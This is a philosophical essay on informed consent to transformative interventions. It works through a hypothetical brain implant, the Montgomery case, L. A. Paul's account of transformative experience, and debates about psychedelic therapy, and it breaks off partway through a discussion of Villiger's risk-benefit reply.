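# Informed Consent to Technology That Changes the Person Who Consents, and the Case of AI Development

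## Informed consent and technologies that change the person who consents

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily, once she has received and understood the relevant information. Surgeons seek it before operating, and researchers before enrolling someone in a trial. The practice assumes that the person can understand what she is agreeing to and judge it by her own values. That assumption is fair for most treatments, but it looks weaker for a technology that would change her values, especially if only people who have already changed can understand life afterwards.

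In an invented case, a surgeon offers Ruth, a forty-year-old court interpreter, a brain implant that would greatly expand her memory and attention. She could remember a whole day's testimony and follow several conversations at once. The device grows into the surrounding tissue, so nobody can remove it. It also tends to change what its users care about. Many drift away from friends and pastimes they had loved for decades and devote themselves to things that used to bore them, and the surgeon cannot predict what those new interests will be. Nearly all users say afterwards that they are glad they had the operation. Ruth is healthy, nobody is pressuring her, and the surgeon is honest. "Earlier self" and "later self" will mean Ruth before and after the operation, without implying that these are two different people.

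### What consent does

A person who consents permits someone else to do something to them, under some description of what that other person will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. If the physician touched him for some other purpose, the man's consent would not cover it.

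Consent is valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Without valid consent, a substantial intrusion into a capable adult's body is normally impermissible, even if her doctors recommend it and other people would benefit.

The part about descriptions matters more for Ruth than for the man in the clinic. Both "fitting a device that widens memory and attention" and "fitting a device that will probably change what Ruth cares about" are true descriptions of her operation. If she is thinking only of memory and attention when she signs, it is doubtful that she has permitted anyone to alter her values. An honest surgeon therefore has to include the likely change of values in the description. It is harder to say whether Ruth can understand that change once it has been described to her.

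Writers on medical ethics usually set four conditions for valid consent. The person must have the capacity to make the decision, someone must disclose the relevant information to her, she must understand it, and she must agree voluntarily. Her agreement isn't voluntary if it is coerced, which roughly means that someone threatens to make her seriously worse off than she is or should be unless she consents. If Ruth's employer threatened to sack her for refusing the implant, her agreement would be suspect. Ethics committees also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgement, although philosophers who have examined the notion tend to think this happens less often than the committees fear. The offer of a vastly better memory might cloud some people's judgement, but we can suppose that it doesn't cloud Ruth's.

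Disclosure often fails to produce understanding. Many people who join clinical trials believe that everything in the trial is meant to benefit them medically, even after being told that they may receive a placebo and that the study exists to produce knowledge. Bioethicists call this the therapeutic misconception. How much understanding valid consent requires is disputed, and some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

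The understanding condition also matters far more for permission than for refusal. If Ruth refuses the implant because of a simple mistake about how it works, the surgeon should try to correct her, but may not operate if she still refuses.

The conditions for informed consent are more demanding when more is at stake. A nurse doesn't need to explain the dangers of a needle prick at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent has to be most robust where an intervention is risky, has a large effect on a life, or raises controversial questions of value, and Ruth's implant meets all three criteria. She also lacks the right that trial participants have to withdraw at any point, because the procedure can't be reversed once the device has grown in. Irreversibility is common in surgery, as with amputation, so it alone can't be what makes her case peculiar. But it does mean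 that she can't try the implant for a month and then decide.

### Material information and the Montgomery case

Nobody can tell a patient everything, so the duty to disclose needs a limit. Under a professional standard, doctors must disclose what doctors customarily disclose. Under a reasonable-person standard, they must disclose what a reasonable patient would find relevant. Under an individual standard, they must disclose what this particular patient would find relevant, given her own idea of a good life, even if that idea is eccentric.

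In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the main opinion in a UK Supreme Court case, Kerr and Reed (2015) trace how British judges moved away from the professional standard. In *Bolam*, an English case of 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if she had followed a practice that a responsible body of practitioners accepted as proper. Members of the House of Lords disagreed in *Sidaway* (1985) over whether the same rule should govern warnings about risk. Lord Diplock thought it should, but Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide and thought doctors should disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would be likely to consider significant. English judges gradually adopted Scarman's view, but the Scottish courts were still applying *Bolam*, with some qualifications, when Nadine Montgomery brought her claim.

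Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She had diabetes and was just over five feet tall. Diabetic mothers' babies tend to carry extra weight on their shoulders, and both sides agreed that there was a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders fail to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. McLellan thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small, and the figures partly support her: about 0.2% for damage to the nerves of the arm, and under 0.1% for a trapped umbilical cord that starves the baby of oxygen. She also testified that if she raised the risk, every such patient would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not believe was in their interests. Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. During the birth, the baby's shoulders stuck, and twelve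 minutes passed between the appearance of his head and his delivery. Lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

The Supreme Court found for Montgomery. Kerr and Reed reasoned that identifying an operation's risks takes medical skill, but deciding whether the patient should hear about them does not. Patients differ in how they weigh length of life against its quality, or appearance against relief from pain, and doctors' medical training does not equip them to make those choices for patients. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or ought to know that this particular patient would. The wording about the particular patient comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, a 1992 Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

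Two further points in the opinion bear on Ruth. Whether a risk is material depends partly on how the outcome would affect the patient's life and how much she wants the benefit, so percentages alone can't settle it. The doctor must also try to help the patient understand, and giving her a lot of technical detail and getting her signature does not meet that duty. Lady Hale, who agreed with Kerr and Reed, added that a patient may bring her own values to the choice, so one woman may accept real danger for the sake of a natural birth and another may not. In that spirit, information is material if it would matter to this person's decision, given what she values.

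Montgomery was about to become a mother for the first time, which many philosophers treat as the standard example of an experience that changes who a person is. This did not affect the case, because she would become a mother whichever of the two delivery methods she chose. She could compare the methods by concerns she already had, for the child's safety and for her own body. The court could therefore take her values as fixed and ask what she needed to know to apply them.

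### Experiences that transform

The vocabulary for experiences that remake a person comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. It brings new senses, great strength and immortality, but vampires must avoid the sun and drink blood, which can come from cows and chickens. The reader's friends have all become vampires. They love it, and they say that a mere human cannot understand why. Their enthusiasm counts for something, but it reflects the preferences they have as vampires, which the reader, still human, does not share.

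An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person cannot know what it will be like before she has had it. In a talk for the website Edge, Paul gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. Some people call it the king of fruits, and others compare eating it to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. If someone who has never tasted durian has to pick between it and pineapple at breakfast in Thailand, she cannot choose by which taste she prefers, but the choice matters little, so she can toss a coin.

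An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values or core preferences. Paul reserves the plain term *transformative experience* for one that also teaches the person something they could not have learned without having it. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that what matters most about this experience is the parent's attachment to their particular child, which nobody can sample in advance. Parents also often come to care about different things. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, concludes that people who become parents because of how they imagine it would feel are not choosing rationally, and neither are people who stay childless for that reason.

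Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, put the difficulty in terms of expected utility, the standard formal account of rational choice. The chooser gives each possible outcome of an option a probability *p* and a utility *u*, a number for how much she would favour that outcome. She multiplies the two and adds up the products:

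expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + …

A choice is rational if no available alternative scores higher on this sum. Someone who has never tasted durian cannot assign a *u* to its taste. She can instead assign a value to discovering the taste, since she knows from experience whether she likes trying new things. This doesn't work if the experience would also change her values, because the scale on which she scores everything else may change too. She is then unsure what number to assign and which scale to use.

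Paul writes about rational choice, and she sets questions of morality aside in the Edge talk. Consent is a moral transaction between two people, and it can be valid even when the choice behind it is poor. In *Sidaway*, Lord Templeman accepted that a patient has the right to make even an unbalanced and irrational judgement about her treatment. Paul's argument therefore needs further premises about what the person must understand before it can show that nobody can give informed consent to being transformed.

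### Circumstances, abilities and values

Some technologies change a person's circumstances. A home dialysis machine, for example, saves a patient several trips to hospital a week but takes up a corner of her bedroom. She can picture this fairly well in advance, and she can judge it by the same concerns she will have when she is living with it.

Other technologies change abilities. Paul imagines a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. An audiologist can tell him a great deal, but not what it is like to hear. Medicine can also take abilities away. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon describe a patient who had cancer removed from the tongue and the floor of the mouth. They based the case on real ones and altered it to protect the people involved. The doctors explained in depth how the surgery would affect eating, drinking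 and speaking, and the explanation satisfied the patient. Six months later the patient was despondent and resentful and struggled to say what was wrong, but did not dispute having heard what to expect. The case fits the idea that a person can have all the facts about a lost ability and still be unprepared for living without it, though it is only one case, and ordinary depression after cancer might explain some of it.

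Some technologies also change values. Psychedelic drugs come close to being a real example, though they are less clear-cut than Ruth's implant. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, laboratory studies have recorded both epistemic and personal transformation in people who took these drugs. The changes that matter here are more fundamental than a change in musical taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* cites studies in which people regarded moral character and personality as the features most central to who someone is, and changes to them as the most drastic.

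Changes to a person's circumstances, abilities and values can overlap. Moving to a new country is a change of circumstances, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists it as a transformative experience. The deaf man who learns to hear may find in ten years that he wants a different life. It is probably best to classify a technology by what it changes directly, then ask what else it affects. The categories are still useful because they differ in what the person lacks when deciding. If only her circumstances will change, she can usually imagine the result and has a settled standard for judging it. If she will gain a new ability, she may still have that standard, but she cannot imagine the result. If her values will change, the standard itself is in doubt, because she may live by a different one afterwards.

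Ruth's implant changes abilities and values together, so it is transformative in Paul's full sense. The surgeon can tell her the infection rate, the proportion of users who leave their jobs or their marriages, and the proportion who say they are glad, but she cannot grasp beforehand what it is like to attend to the world in that way, or to care about whatever she will then care about. The *consent gap* is the part of what matters to her decision that she cannot grasp until the implant has altered her. The test in *Montgomery* fits this gap awkwardly. Kerr and Reed framed the test around risks of injury, and it is not obvious that losing interest in one's oldest friends, and being glad of it, is an injury. Yet the prospect would surely matter to Ruth as she is now, and the court told doctors to attend to what matters to the particular patient.

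## The argument that nobody can give informed consent to being transformed

Ruth has an honest surgeon, a sound mind and all the time she wants, and there is still something about the implant that she can't take in before the operation. Some philosophers think this makes informed consent to such a change impossible. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. Consent to a serious intervention is valid only if the person understands what is material to her decision.
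2. If the intervention would transform her, what is material includes what the changed life is like and what she will then value.
3. She can grasp those things only by undergoing the change.
4. Once she has undergone it, she is too late to permit it, and she judges it by values that it has altered.

So nobody can give informed consent to being transformed at the only time when it would count.

Jacobs (2023) makes much the same argument in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* about a treatment that combines talking therapy with a drug such as psilocybin. According to Villiger (2024) in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Paul comes close to this view in her 2014 book. She suggests that if consent depends on our ability to understand how we would value the possible outcomes, people may be unable to consent even to becoming parents.

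Premises 1 to 3 are enough to rule out informed consent before the operation, and premise 4 is meant to rule out obtaining it afterwards.

### The case for each premise

Consent is almost trivially uninformed if the person has missed something material. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that such consent also fails to make the operation permissible. Someone could agree that Ruth can't be fully informed and still think the surgeon may operate once she has said yes. Ordinary cases make the premise attractive, though. In one of Jacobs's examples, a patient who badly wants children accepts a treatment without knowing that it may well leave her infertile. Something has gone wrong, even though she signed the form.

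Jacobs supports premise 2 with a study in which researchers gave psilocybin to people who wanted to stop smoking. The volunteers smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried and failed to quit an average of seven times. Many of those who did quit said later that quitting was one of the least important effects of the study. This doesn't quite prove premise 2, because they were judging after the change, and information is material only if it matters to the person while they are deciding. But few smokers would be indifferent to learning that a treatment might change their priorities so much that quitting would hardly matter to them.

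Changes like these are far from certain. In an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies that Jacobs cites, 18% of participants reported changes in their values that they welcomed, and 5% reported changes for the worse. Villiger thinks that a non-negligible chance of transformation is enough to raise the problem, because the patient can't tell in advance whether she will be among those who change. That extends the argument a long way, perhaps too far, since almost any major operation carries some chance of changing what a patient cares about.

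To support premise 3, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains, but she has never seen a colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul focuses on Mary just before she leaves, when she can't tell whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if she somehow knew that she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what it is like to feel joy at seeing red.

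Something similar holds for Ruth. Even if the surgeon could predict that she would lose interest in her choir and become absorbed in medieval land records, she still wouldn't see the appeal of the records or why the choir had come to seem dull. Asking people who have been through it may not help much. Paul doubts that even a perfect duplicate of you, who had the experience and reported back, could tell you enough. Jacobs compares talking to former patients with asking a Carthusian monk about a lifetime of near-silence, which reduces the uncertainty but doesn't give you the monk's outlook. Mary's case is probably a better model for sensations than for values, since many people who have never wanted to be monks have some idea of why monks value that life.

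Premise 4 makes two claims. The first is about timing. If the surgeon operated without permission and Ruth woke up delighted, she could forgive the surgeon, but she still would not have consented to the operation. The second is about the standard she would use to judge the operation afterward. It weakens the evidence most likely to reassure her, the satisfaction of former users, because people would be just as satisfied with a device that did nothing except make them glad to own it. The enthusiasm of Paul's vampires has the same flaw.

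### Why a preview does not help

Ruth could try the changed life before consenting, but she would not learn what she most needs to know if the trial left her values alone. Suppose the surgeon has a headset that imitates only the implant's effects on memory and attention for a week. She would discover what it is like to follow several conversations at once while still caring about her old friends. Many of the implant's users no longer care about theirs, and the headset would not show her what that is like.

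So the headset would have to change her values too. But then, for that week, it would do to her what the implant does, and the surgeon would need her informed consent to the headset for the same reasons. A preview of the preview would either leave out what she needs to know or be another change she can't yet understand. However many previews she adds, she must enter the first one that really informs her without being informed about it.

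It is also unclear whether Ruth's old values would return when she took the headset off. If they did, she would remember having been bored by her oldest friend but might no longer understand why that had seemed reasonable. If they didn't, the headset would already have transformed her.

Weaker imitations are safe, but they leave out too much. Villiger allows that a patient might learn about some of a psychedelic's visual effects from a virtual-reality video, but not about the inner sensations and insights, which he considers the significant part. In *Transformative Experiences*, an essay for an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, Jennett says much the same about wearing a blindfold to learn what becoming blind would be like.

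With psychedelic drugs, this regress is a practical problem. A dose strong enough to show a patient what the treatment is like is already a dose of the treatment, and Villiger notes that a single session can change a person in ways that are hard to reverse. Someone who took psilocybin years ago knows something about its immediate effects, but she took her first dose without knowing what it would be like. Jacobs sees no obvious reason why she would be immune to a change of values the next time. He adds that if clinics accepted only experienced users, newcomers would have a reason to take the drug unsupervised or to lie about having taken it.

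The regress has a weak point. Informed consent is less demanding when less is at stake, and a week that leaves no trace is a much smaller matter than a permanent implant. Ruth could perhaps give valid consent to the headset with little information and come back better informed about the operation. But the week would have to be fully reversible, including its effect on what she wants next, and that would be hard to achieve with a device that works by changing what people want.

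### The clinician's dilemma

Paul's example is a person who carries out her own choice, but in medicine the patient decides and someone else performs the procedure. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon ask what that other person should do, using cases from plastic surgery.

One of their patients, aged 38, had had a mastectomy and radiotherapy for breast cancer, felt "ugly and scarred", and asked about reconstruction. The surgeons could build a new breast from abdominal skin and fat, in an operation that typically lasts eight hours. They might have to remove the new breast if the transplanted blood vessels became blocked. The radiotherapy had also made poor healing more likely. The patient heard about the healing risk and still wanted the operation, which succeeded. Six months later the patient was more comfortable with how the result looked, but said it didn't feel like their body.

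Another patient, aged 50, had lost the middle finger of the dominant hand to a circular saw. Surgeons could try to reattach it, which would mean complex surgery and months of physiotherapy, or close the stump, which was quicker but might leave the patient unable to hold small objects securely in a fist. The patient couldn't "be bothered" with rehabilitation and wanted to get back to work, so chose the stump. Three months later the patient thought this had been a good decision. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon agree that it may well have been, but point out that the patient had never lived with such a hand and could have felt very differently. They think the clinician would have found it hard to know how far to press the information about possible outcomes.

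In such cases the clinician has to judge whether the patient has given informed consent. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that the clinician gets stuck either way:

- If the clinician treats the decision as transformative, the usual assumption that a capable patient can weigh up her options fails, and the clinician has no grounds for choosing what to tell her.
- If the clinician treats the decision as a normal one, there ought to be an answer to the question of how much information is enough. No amount of reflection will produce that answer, because the decision isn't a normal one.

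They expect most clinicians to treat these decisions as normal, because no guidance exists for doing anything else. The consent procedure then appears to have worked. The clinician may seem to have fully respected the autonomy of a patient who is struggling with the decision, and a patient with unusual preferences may seem not to have understood the information.

The dilemma is real, but it seems narrower than Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon make it. A surgeon who regards breast reconstruction as transformative still has good reason to mention the eight hours and the blocked vessels, since those matter to the patient's present values. But the surgeon has no standard for deciding what else to tell the patient. The two cases are also better evidence about unfamiliar experience than about changed values, because neither patient clearly came to care about different things. The one who lost a finger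 seems to have wanted much the same after the operation as before.

Clinicians can't avoid the problem by refusing to perform transformative procedures, either. Jacobs points to parents who must choose between their child's death and permanent disability. Every option, including doing nothing, may change the parents profoundly.

### How the consent gap differs from other failures of consent

Doctors have remedies for most of the ways in which consent goes wrong. None of them closes the consent gap.

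In Jennett's example of ordinary risk, a dermatologist offers to freeze a wart off a patient's finger. She can describe the possible pain and blistering and say that such warts come back 19.5% of the time. The patient doesn't know whether this wart will return, but does know what that would be like and how annoying it would be. Consenting to an experimental cancer drug is harder because nobody yet knows the probabilities. But Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon observe that doctors can still name the harms, such as a severe allergic reaction or death, and that further trials would largely solve the problem. Ruth, by contrast, could know the exact probability of every outcome and still be unable to judge how good or bad the resulting life would be.

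Ruth's surgeon has concealed nothing, including the drift in users' values, and we can suppose that the form is clear. So any problem with her consent is not one that the surgeon could fix by being more honest or rewriting the form.

A longer conversation might help more. The bioethicists Smith and Sisti have proposed an enhanced consent procedure for psychedelic treatment. Clinicians would warn patients that they may become more spiritual, whatever they believe now, and ask whether this would be difficult for them. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon reply that this only raises the bar for information, which is the wrong thing to look for. Jacobs thinks that patients who have had this conversation will usually understand enough to authorise the treatment, though not enough to tell whether it fits their values. His view seems better, because a warning that her values may change is itself material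 to Ruth, and she would be worse placed to decide without it.

Lack of capacity is a different problem. Guidelines from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, require that a patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it to decide, and communicate the decision. Someone with dementia may fail this test when deciding about long-term medication but pass it when deciding about immediate pain relief. Ruth would pass on any normal reading, though one can ask how she could "use" information about a life she can't imagine. Villiger objects that Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon make transformation look like a problem of capacity. He argues that no sensible standard of capacity would be so high that doctors and judges failed it too, so the problem must be one of understanding. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon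 explicitly say that their patients have capacity. When a patient lacks capacity, a relative can often decide for her, but this wouldn't solve Ruth's problem, because her sister has never had the implant either.

The phrase "consent gap" is also used differently in writing about personal data. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) use it for cases where people agree to the initial use of their data to train AI but cannot meaningfully consent to everything that AI systems may later produce from it.

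### Which premise each reply denies

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so anyone who thinks Ruth can give informed consent has to reject at least one of them.

Critics of premise 1 hold that consent can be valid with less understanding than the premise requires. One writer, in a post about abortion on a BMJ blog, leans this way, observing that the law treats uncertainty as normal and not as a threat to autonomy. Jacobs himself partly agrees, since he accepts that patients can authorise a treatment without being able to tell whether it suits them. One could deny premise 2 by saying that Ruth need only ask whether the operation fits the person she is now, so what her later life would be like for her is not material.

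Premise 3 has several critics. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that a new experience resembles familiar ones, and that this resemblance gives us partial knowledge of it, which is often sufficient to estimate its value. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like for a person depends on facts about the experience and about her that she can learn in advance. Villiger's own reply is that a severely depressed patient can understand what a transformation would mean for her without imagining it, because she knows that her present state is bad and that the treatment has a good record of relieving it. This reply hardly applies to Ruth, who is healthy and has no such state to escape.

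The part of premise 4 about timing is hard to dispute, since permission has to come before the act. The part about altered values is more open to challenge. Ruth may live with the implant for forty years, and one could argue that she can judge that life better while living it than she could when she was afraid of it.

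## How much a person must understand for consent to be valid

Premise 1 of the argument is that consent to a serious intervention is valid only if the person understands what is material to her decision. Patients often understand less than this, and sign for operations that they couldn't describe the next day. So either doctors wrong a great many people by operating without valid consent, or consent can be valid with less understanding than premise 1 requires.

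So far, Ruth's surgeon has been able to tell her how the implant went for other people. To test the limits of each view of consent, suppose now that Ruth would be the first person to have it. Animal studies suggest that it will widen her memory and attention and may change what she cares about, but nobody knows how likely that change is or what direction it would take. As before, she is healthy and her surgeon is honest.

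### Dougherty's three conditions

Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), separates three conditions that are easy to run together:

- The *disclosure condition* concerns what the surgeon tells Ruth about the operation, its purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives.
- The *description condition* requires Ruth to understand, in rudimentary terms, what the surgeon is going to do.
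- The *context condition* requires her to understand the purpose, risks and benefits of the operation, and to know the same sort of thing about the alternatives.

Dougherty accepts all three, though the description condition only tentatively, and gives each its own rationale.

The rationale for disclosure comes from an example by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian who takes a short cut across the site gets hurt. Whether the officials can defend themselves by saying that the pedestrian chose to walk there depends partly on whether they had publicised the danger. Similarly, if a surgeon removes a man's prostate without telling him that this will make him sterile, and the man would not have signed the consent form had he known, the surgeon can't use the signature as a defence.

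This duty covers only what the surgeon can reasonably be expected to know. Dougherty imagines one researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, before anyone had discovered the dangers of radioactivity, and another who did so in 2000 without mentioning those dangers. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher's silence invalidated the consent. Ruth, as the first recipient, is in much the same position as the patient in 1900, except that her surgeon knows that a lot is unknown and has to tell her so.

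Surprises are a problem for the description condition. Suppose Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented with almost no idea of what Taylor will do. Dougherty answers that Cameron has a rough class of acts in mind, which is why the consent wouldn't cover a surprise punch. But suppose Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm, which makes the fingers curl up by themselves, and Cameron had no idea this was possible. Dougherty leans towards saying that Cameron can't consent to something so novel, although Cameron's wish for a new experience may make it permissible anyway. Dougherty admits that the debate is finely balanced.

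Ruth is better placed than Cameron in one way, since she has lost interest in things before and knows what it is like for her priorities to shift. She can probably form a rough idea of the kinds of change she is willing to permit. But if she pictures new hobbies and less close friendships, and wakes up indifferent to cruelty, she has not permitted that, any more than Cameron permitted the punch. And unlike Cameron, who would protest, she might no longer see anything to protest about.

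Dougherty defends the context condition with a case in which disclosure is impossible. A medic finds a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. The medic can:

- pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis;
- wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee; or
- prop up the structure with a beam that will crush the refugee's foot.

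In a case Dougherty discusses, a medic and a refugee share no language. The medic mimes pulling, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained everything that gestures can explain, and the refugee understands that the medic is going to move them. Dougherty still thinks the consent is invalid, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. Since doing nothing is also dangerous, the medic has to act on the refugee's best interests instead.

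The context condition requires a person to understand only that the major risks and benefits exist, roughly how large they are, and that there are alternatives. A person can take responsibility for not understanding the rest. One might object that a novice diver who has never heard of water pressure can't accept the risks of pressure. Dougherty replies that people can know that a risk exists, and roughly how large it is, without knowing its nature. For example, a doctor can explain that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects even if the patient never understands what those side effects are.

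This counts against premise 1 as stated. Ruth may be unable to grasp what her later life would be like, but if there are former users, the surgeon can tell her how many of them drifted away from their friends. Her present values, the only standard she has, let her judge that this would be a heavy loss, so she would know the size of the risk. If she is the first recipient, though, she doesn't have even a rough idea of the odds, and her case starts to resemble the refugee's.

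Ruth knows she is missing something, but the refugee may not. According to *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* (2022), false beliefs often undermine valid consent, but "suspending ignorance", roughly holding no belief either way, does not. On that view, Ruth could consent as long as she had no false beliefs about the outcome. That seems too lenient for something irreversible, because knowing that you have no idea how large a risk is doesn't help you estimate it. And if her consent does fail, the operation can't be justified by her best interests, since she loses little by staying as she is.

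In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor goes further and argues that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decisions less autonomous. Even if Taylor is right, the man who lost his prostate still has a complaint, because the surgeon had a duty to tell him.

### Consent with very little understanding

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich reject the context condition in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018). They argue that a person needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to permit. The last requires that she and the other person have the same understanding of which rights she is waiving. She doesn't need to know what the experience will be like. In one of their examples, Ezra agrees to have sex for the first time and is disappointed because films had led him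 to expect something magical. They argue that his consent was valid because he knew how and where his partner was going to touch him.

Vincent's case is harder. He is squeamish and agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy, picturing the thin kind that nurses use to draw blood. The doctor uses a much wider one, which Vincent would have refused if he had looked at it. According to Millum and Bromwich, whether he consented depends on what he and the doctor communicated. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, whatever he was picturing. If he took it to mean the thin kind and the doctor meant the wide kind, communication failed and he has not consented to anything. The same could happen to Ruth with a phrase like "a change in your priorities", which the surgeon might use to mean the loss of a marriage and Ruth might take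 to mean the loss of a hobby.

On this view, risks matter because of what the doctor does with the information. In one example, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and is thinking of joining a trial of an experimental vaccine. In one version, his doctor tells him about the two risks she knows of and adds that there may be others. There are two others, which no scientist has suspected. His consent is valid, since otherwise nobody could consent to an experimental drug. In another version, the doctor knows about a third risk and hides it, and his consent is invalid. Miguel understands the same two risks in both versions, so his understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich think his consent is invalid in the second version because the doctor takes illegitimate control of his decision by hiding the third risk.

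This account counts Ruth's consent as valid even if she is the first recipient, because she understands that the surgeon will fit a permanent device that may alter what she cares about, and the surgeon hides nothing. But it also seems to count the refugee's consent as valid, since the refugee understands the proposal to move them and the medic is not trying to control them. Dougherty's account looks better on this point, because it is hard to believe that a thumbs-up from someone who has never heard about a 50% risk of paralysis gives permission to impose that risk.

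Millum and Bromwich allow that doctors may have a separate duty to help patients decide well. So the surgeon could fail Ruth as a doctor even if operating on her doesn't violate her rights.

### Psychedelic therapy as a test case

Psychedelic-assisted therapy is probably the nearest thing in current medicine to Ruth's operation. The evidence that it changes people's values is suggestive but thin. Jacobs cites several studies in which participants, some healthy and some ill, scored higher on openness in the weeks and months after taking a psychedelic. Openness is a personality trait that covers intellectual curiosity, sensitivity to art and attention to one's own feelings. Patients have also described new priorities and habits, including a lasting switch to a vegetarian diet, and people in one follow-up still reported changes four and a half years after treatment. In the pooled analysis of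 psilocybin studies that found changes in values, 25% of participants said their relationships with other people had improved and 7% said they had got worse. Across the studies that Villiger reviews, an average of 76% of participants (range 58% to 94%) rated their sessions among the most meaningful experiences of their lives 6 to 14 months later.

It isn't clear how much of this the drug causes. Recovering from severe depression, or living with a cancer diagnosis, might change anyone's priorities. Jacobs doubts that this explains the vegetarians, and points out that people who took psilocybin to stop smoking reported similar shifts. The size of the effects also varies between research centres. Placebo-controlled trials are hard to run because the drug's effects are so obvious to the person taking it, and Villiger notes that psychedelics may amplify whatever the patient already expects. When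 he wrote in early 2024, most results came from small early trials, and researchers had published only two phase 2 trials, which are usually the first to test whether a treatment works.

Jacobs thinks the possibility is serious enough to matter for consent. He distinguishes two purposes of informed consent: authorising the doctor to do something that would otherwise be a trespass, and helping the patient choose a treatment that fits her values. Authorising can take very little understanding. You can pay $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides, for the promise of a surprise if it lands on one. That may be silly, but it is your own decision. Medicine requires more understanding than gambling, but Jacobs thinks a careful enough conversation can still let the patient authorise the treatment. He thinks no procedure can help her choose the one that fits her values.

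He considers the objection that it should be enough to tell the patient she cannot understand part of the treatment. He replies that doctors would not accept this for any other material fact.

Jacobs accepts that informed consent to the transformative part of the treatment is impossible, but he doesn't conclude that the treatment is wrong. He in effect rejects premise 1, arguing that nobody can have a duty to obtain consent that is impossible to obtain, and that the patient's authorisation can still be valid without it. He notes that doctors already treat unconscious patients under other rules, and he suggests replacing "informed consent" with a phrase like "reflective commitment". Patients should also hear that the treatment may be one of the most meaningful experiences of their lives, that this isn't always pleasant, and that their original illness may later seem minor in comparison.

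For Ruth, this would make the operation permissible without giving the surgeon much reason to do it. Unlike an unconscious patient, she doesn't need treatment. Jacobs suggests that doctors might keep psychedelic therapy as a third or fourth resort if it works no better than existing treatments, and the only published trial comparing the two directly had found no significant difference in their antidepressant effects. Without the operation, Ruth would stay healthy with an ordinary memory, which is hard to improve on. If she is the first recipient, the warning meant to help her authorise the operation would be only that she may change and nobody knows how.

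### Villiger's reply and what it needs

Villiger accepts Jacobs's demanding standard for the sake of argument and tries to show that some patients meet it. Smith and Sisti had pointed out that we accept people's consent to marriages and new jobs that they can't fully imagine. Villiger replies that these cases differ from a single psychedelic session, because a relationship changes people gradually, with chances to stop along the way, and people can leave a job.

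Villiger begins with how the patient's life is going now, and borrows from the philosopher McKinnon's account of gender transition. McKinnon reduces the choice to four outcomes: a trans person transitions or doesn't, and is happy or unhappy. Many trans people know from experience that they have almost no chance of being happy without transitioning. They don't know the odds of being happy afterwards, but transition can hardly make things worse and may make them much better, so choosing it is rational. He thinks a severely depressed patient is in a similar position.

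The treatment could still leave her worse off, so she needs a rough idea of four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the treatment improves her life and *b* the size of the improvement, and let *q* be the chance that it makes her life worse and *h* the size of the harm. In the terms of expected utility, the treatment is worth having if

*p* × *b* > *q* × *h*

For *p*, Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57% of patients responded to treatment, and for *b*, he notes that 45% went into remission. For *q*, he cites negative symptoms after the session in 0.9% of 250 participants at Johns Hopkins University and 0.9% of 110 at a Swiss laboratory, about three people in all. For *h*, he cites a review of 43 studies that found no serious long-term harm directly attributable to the drug.

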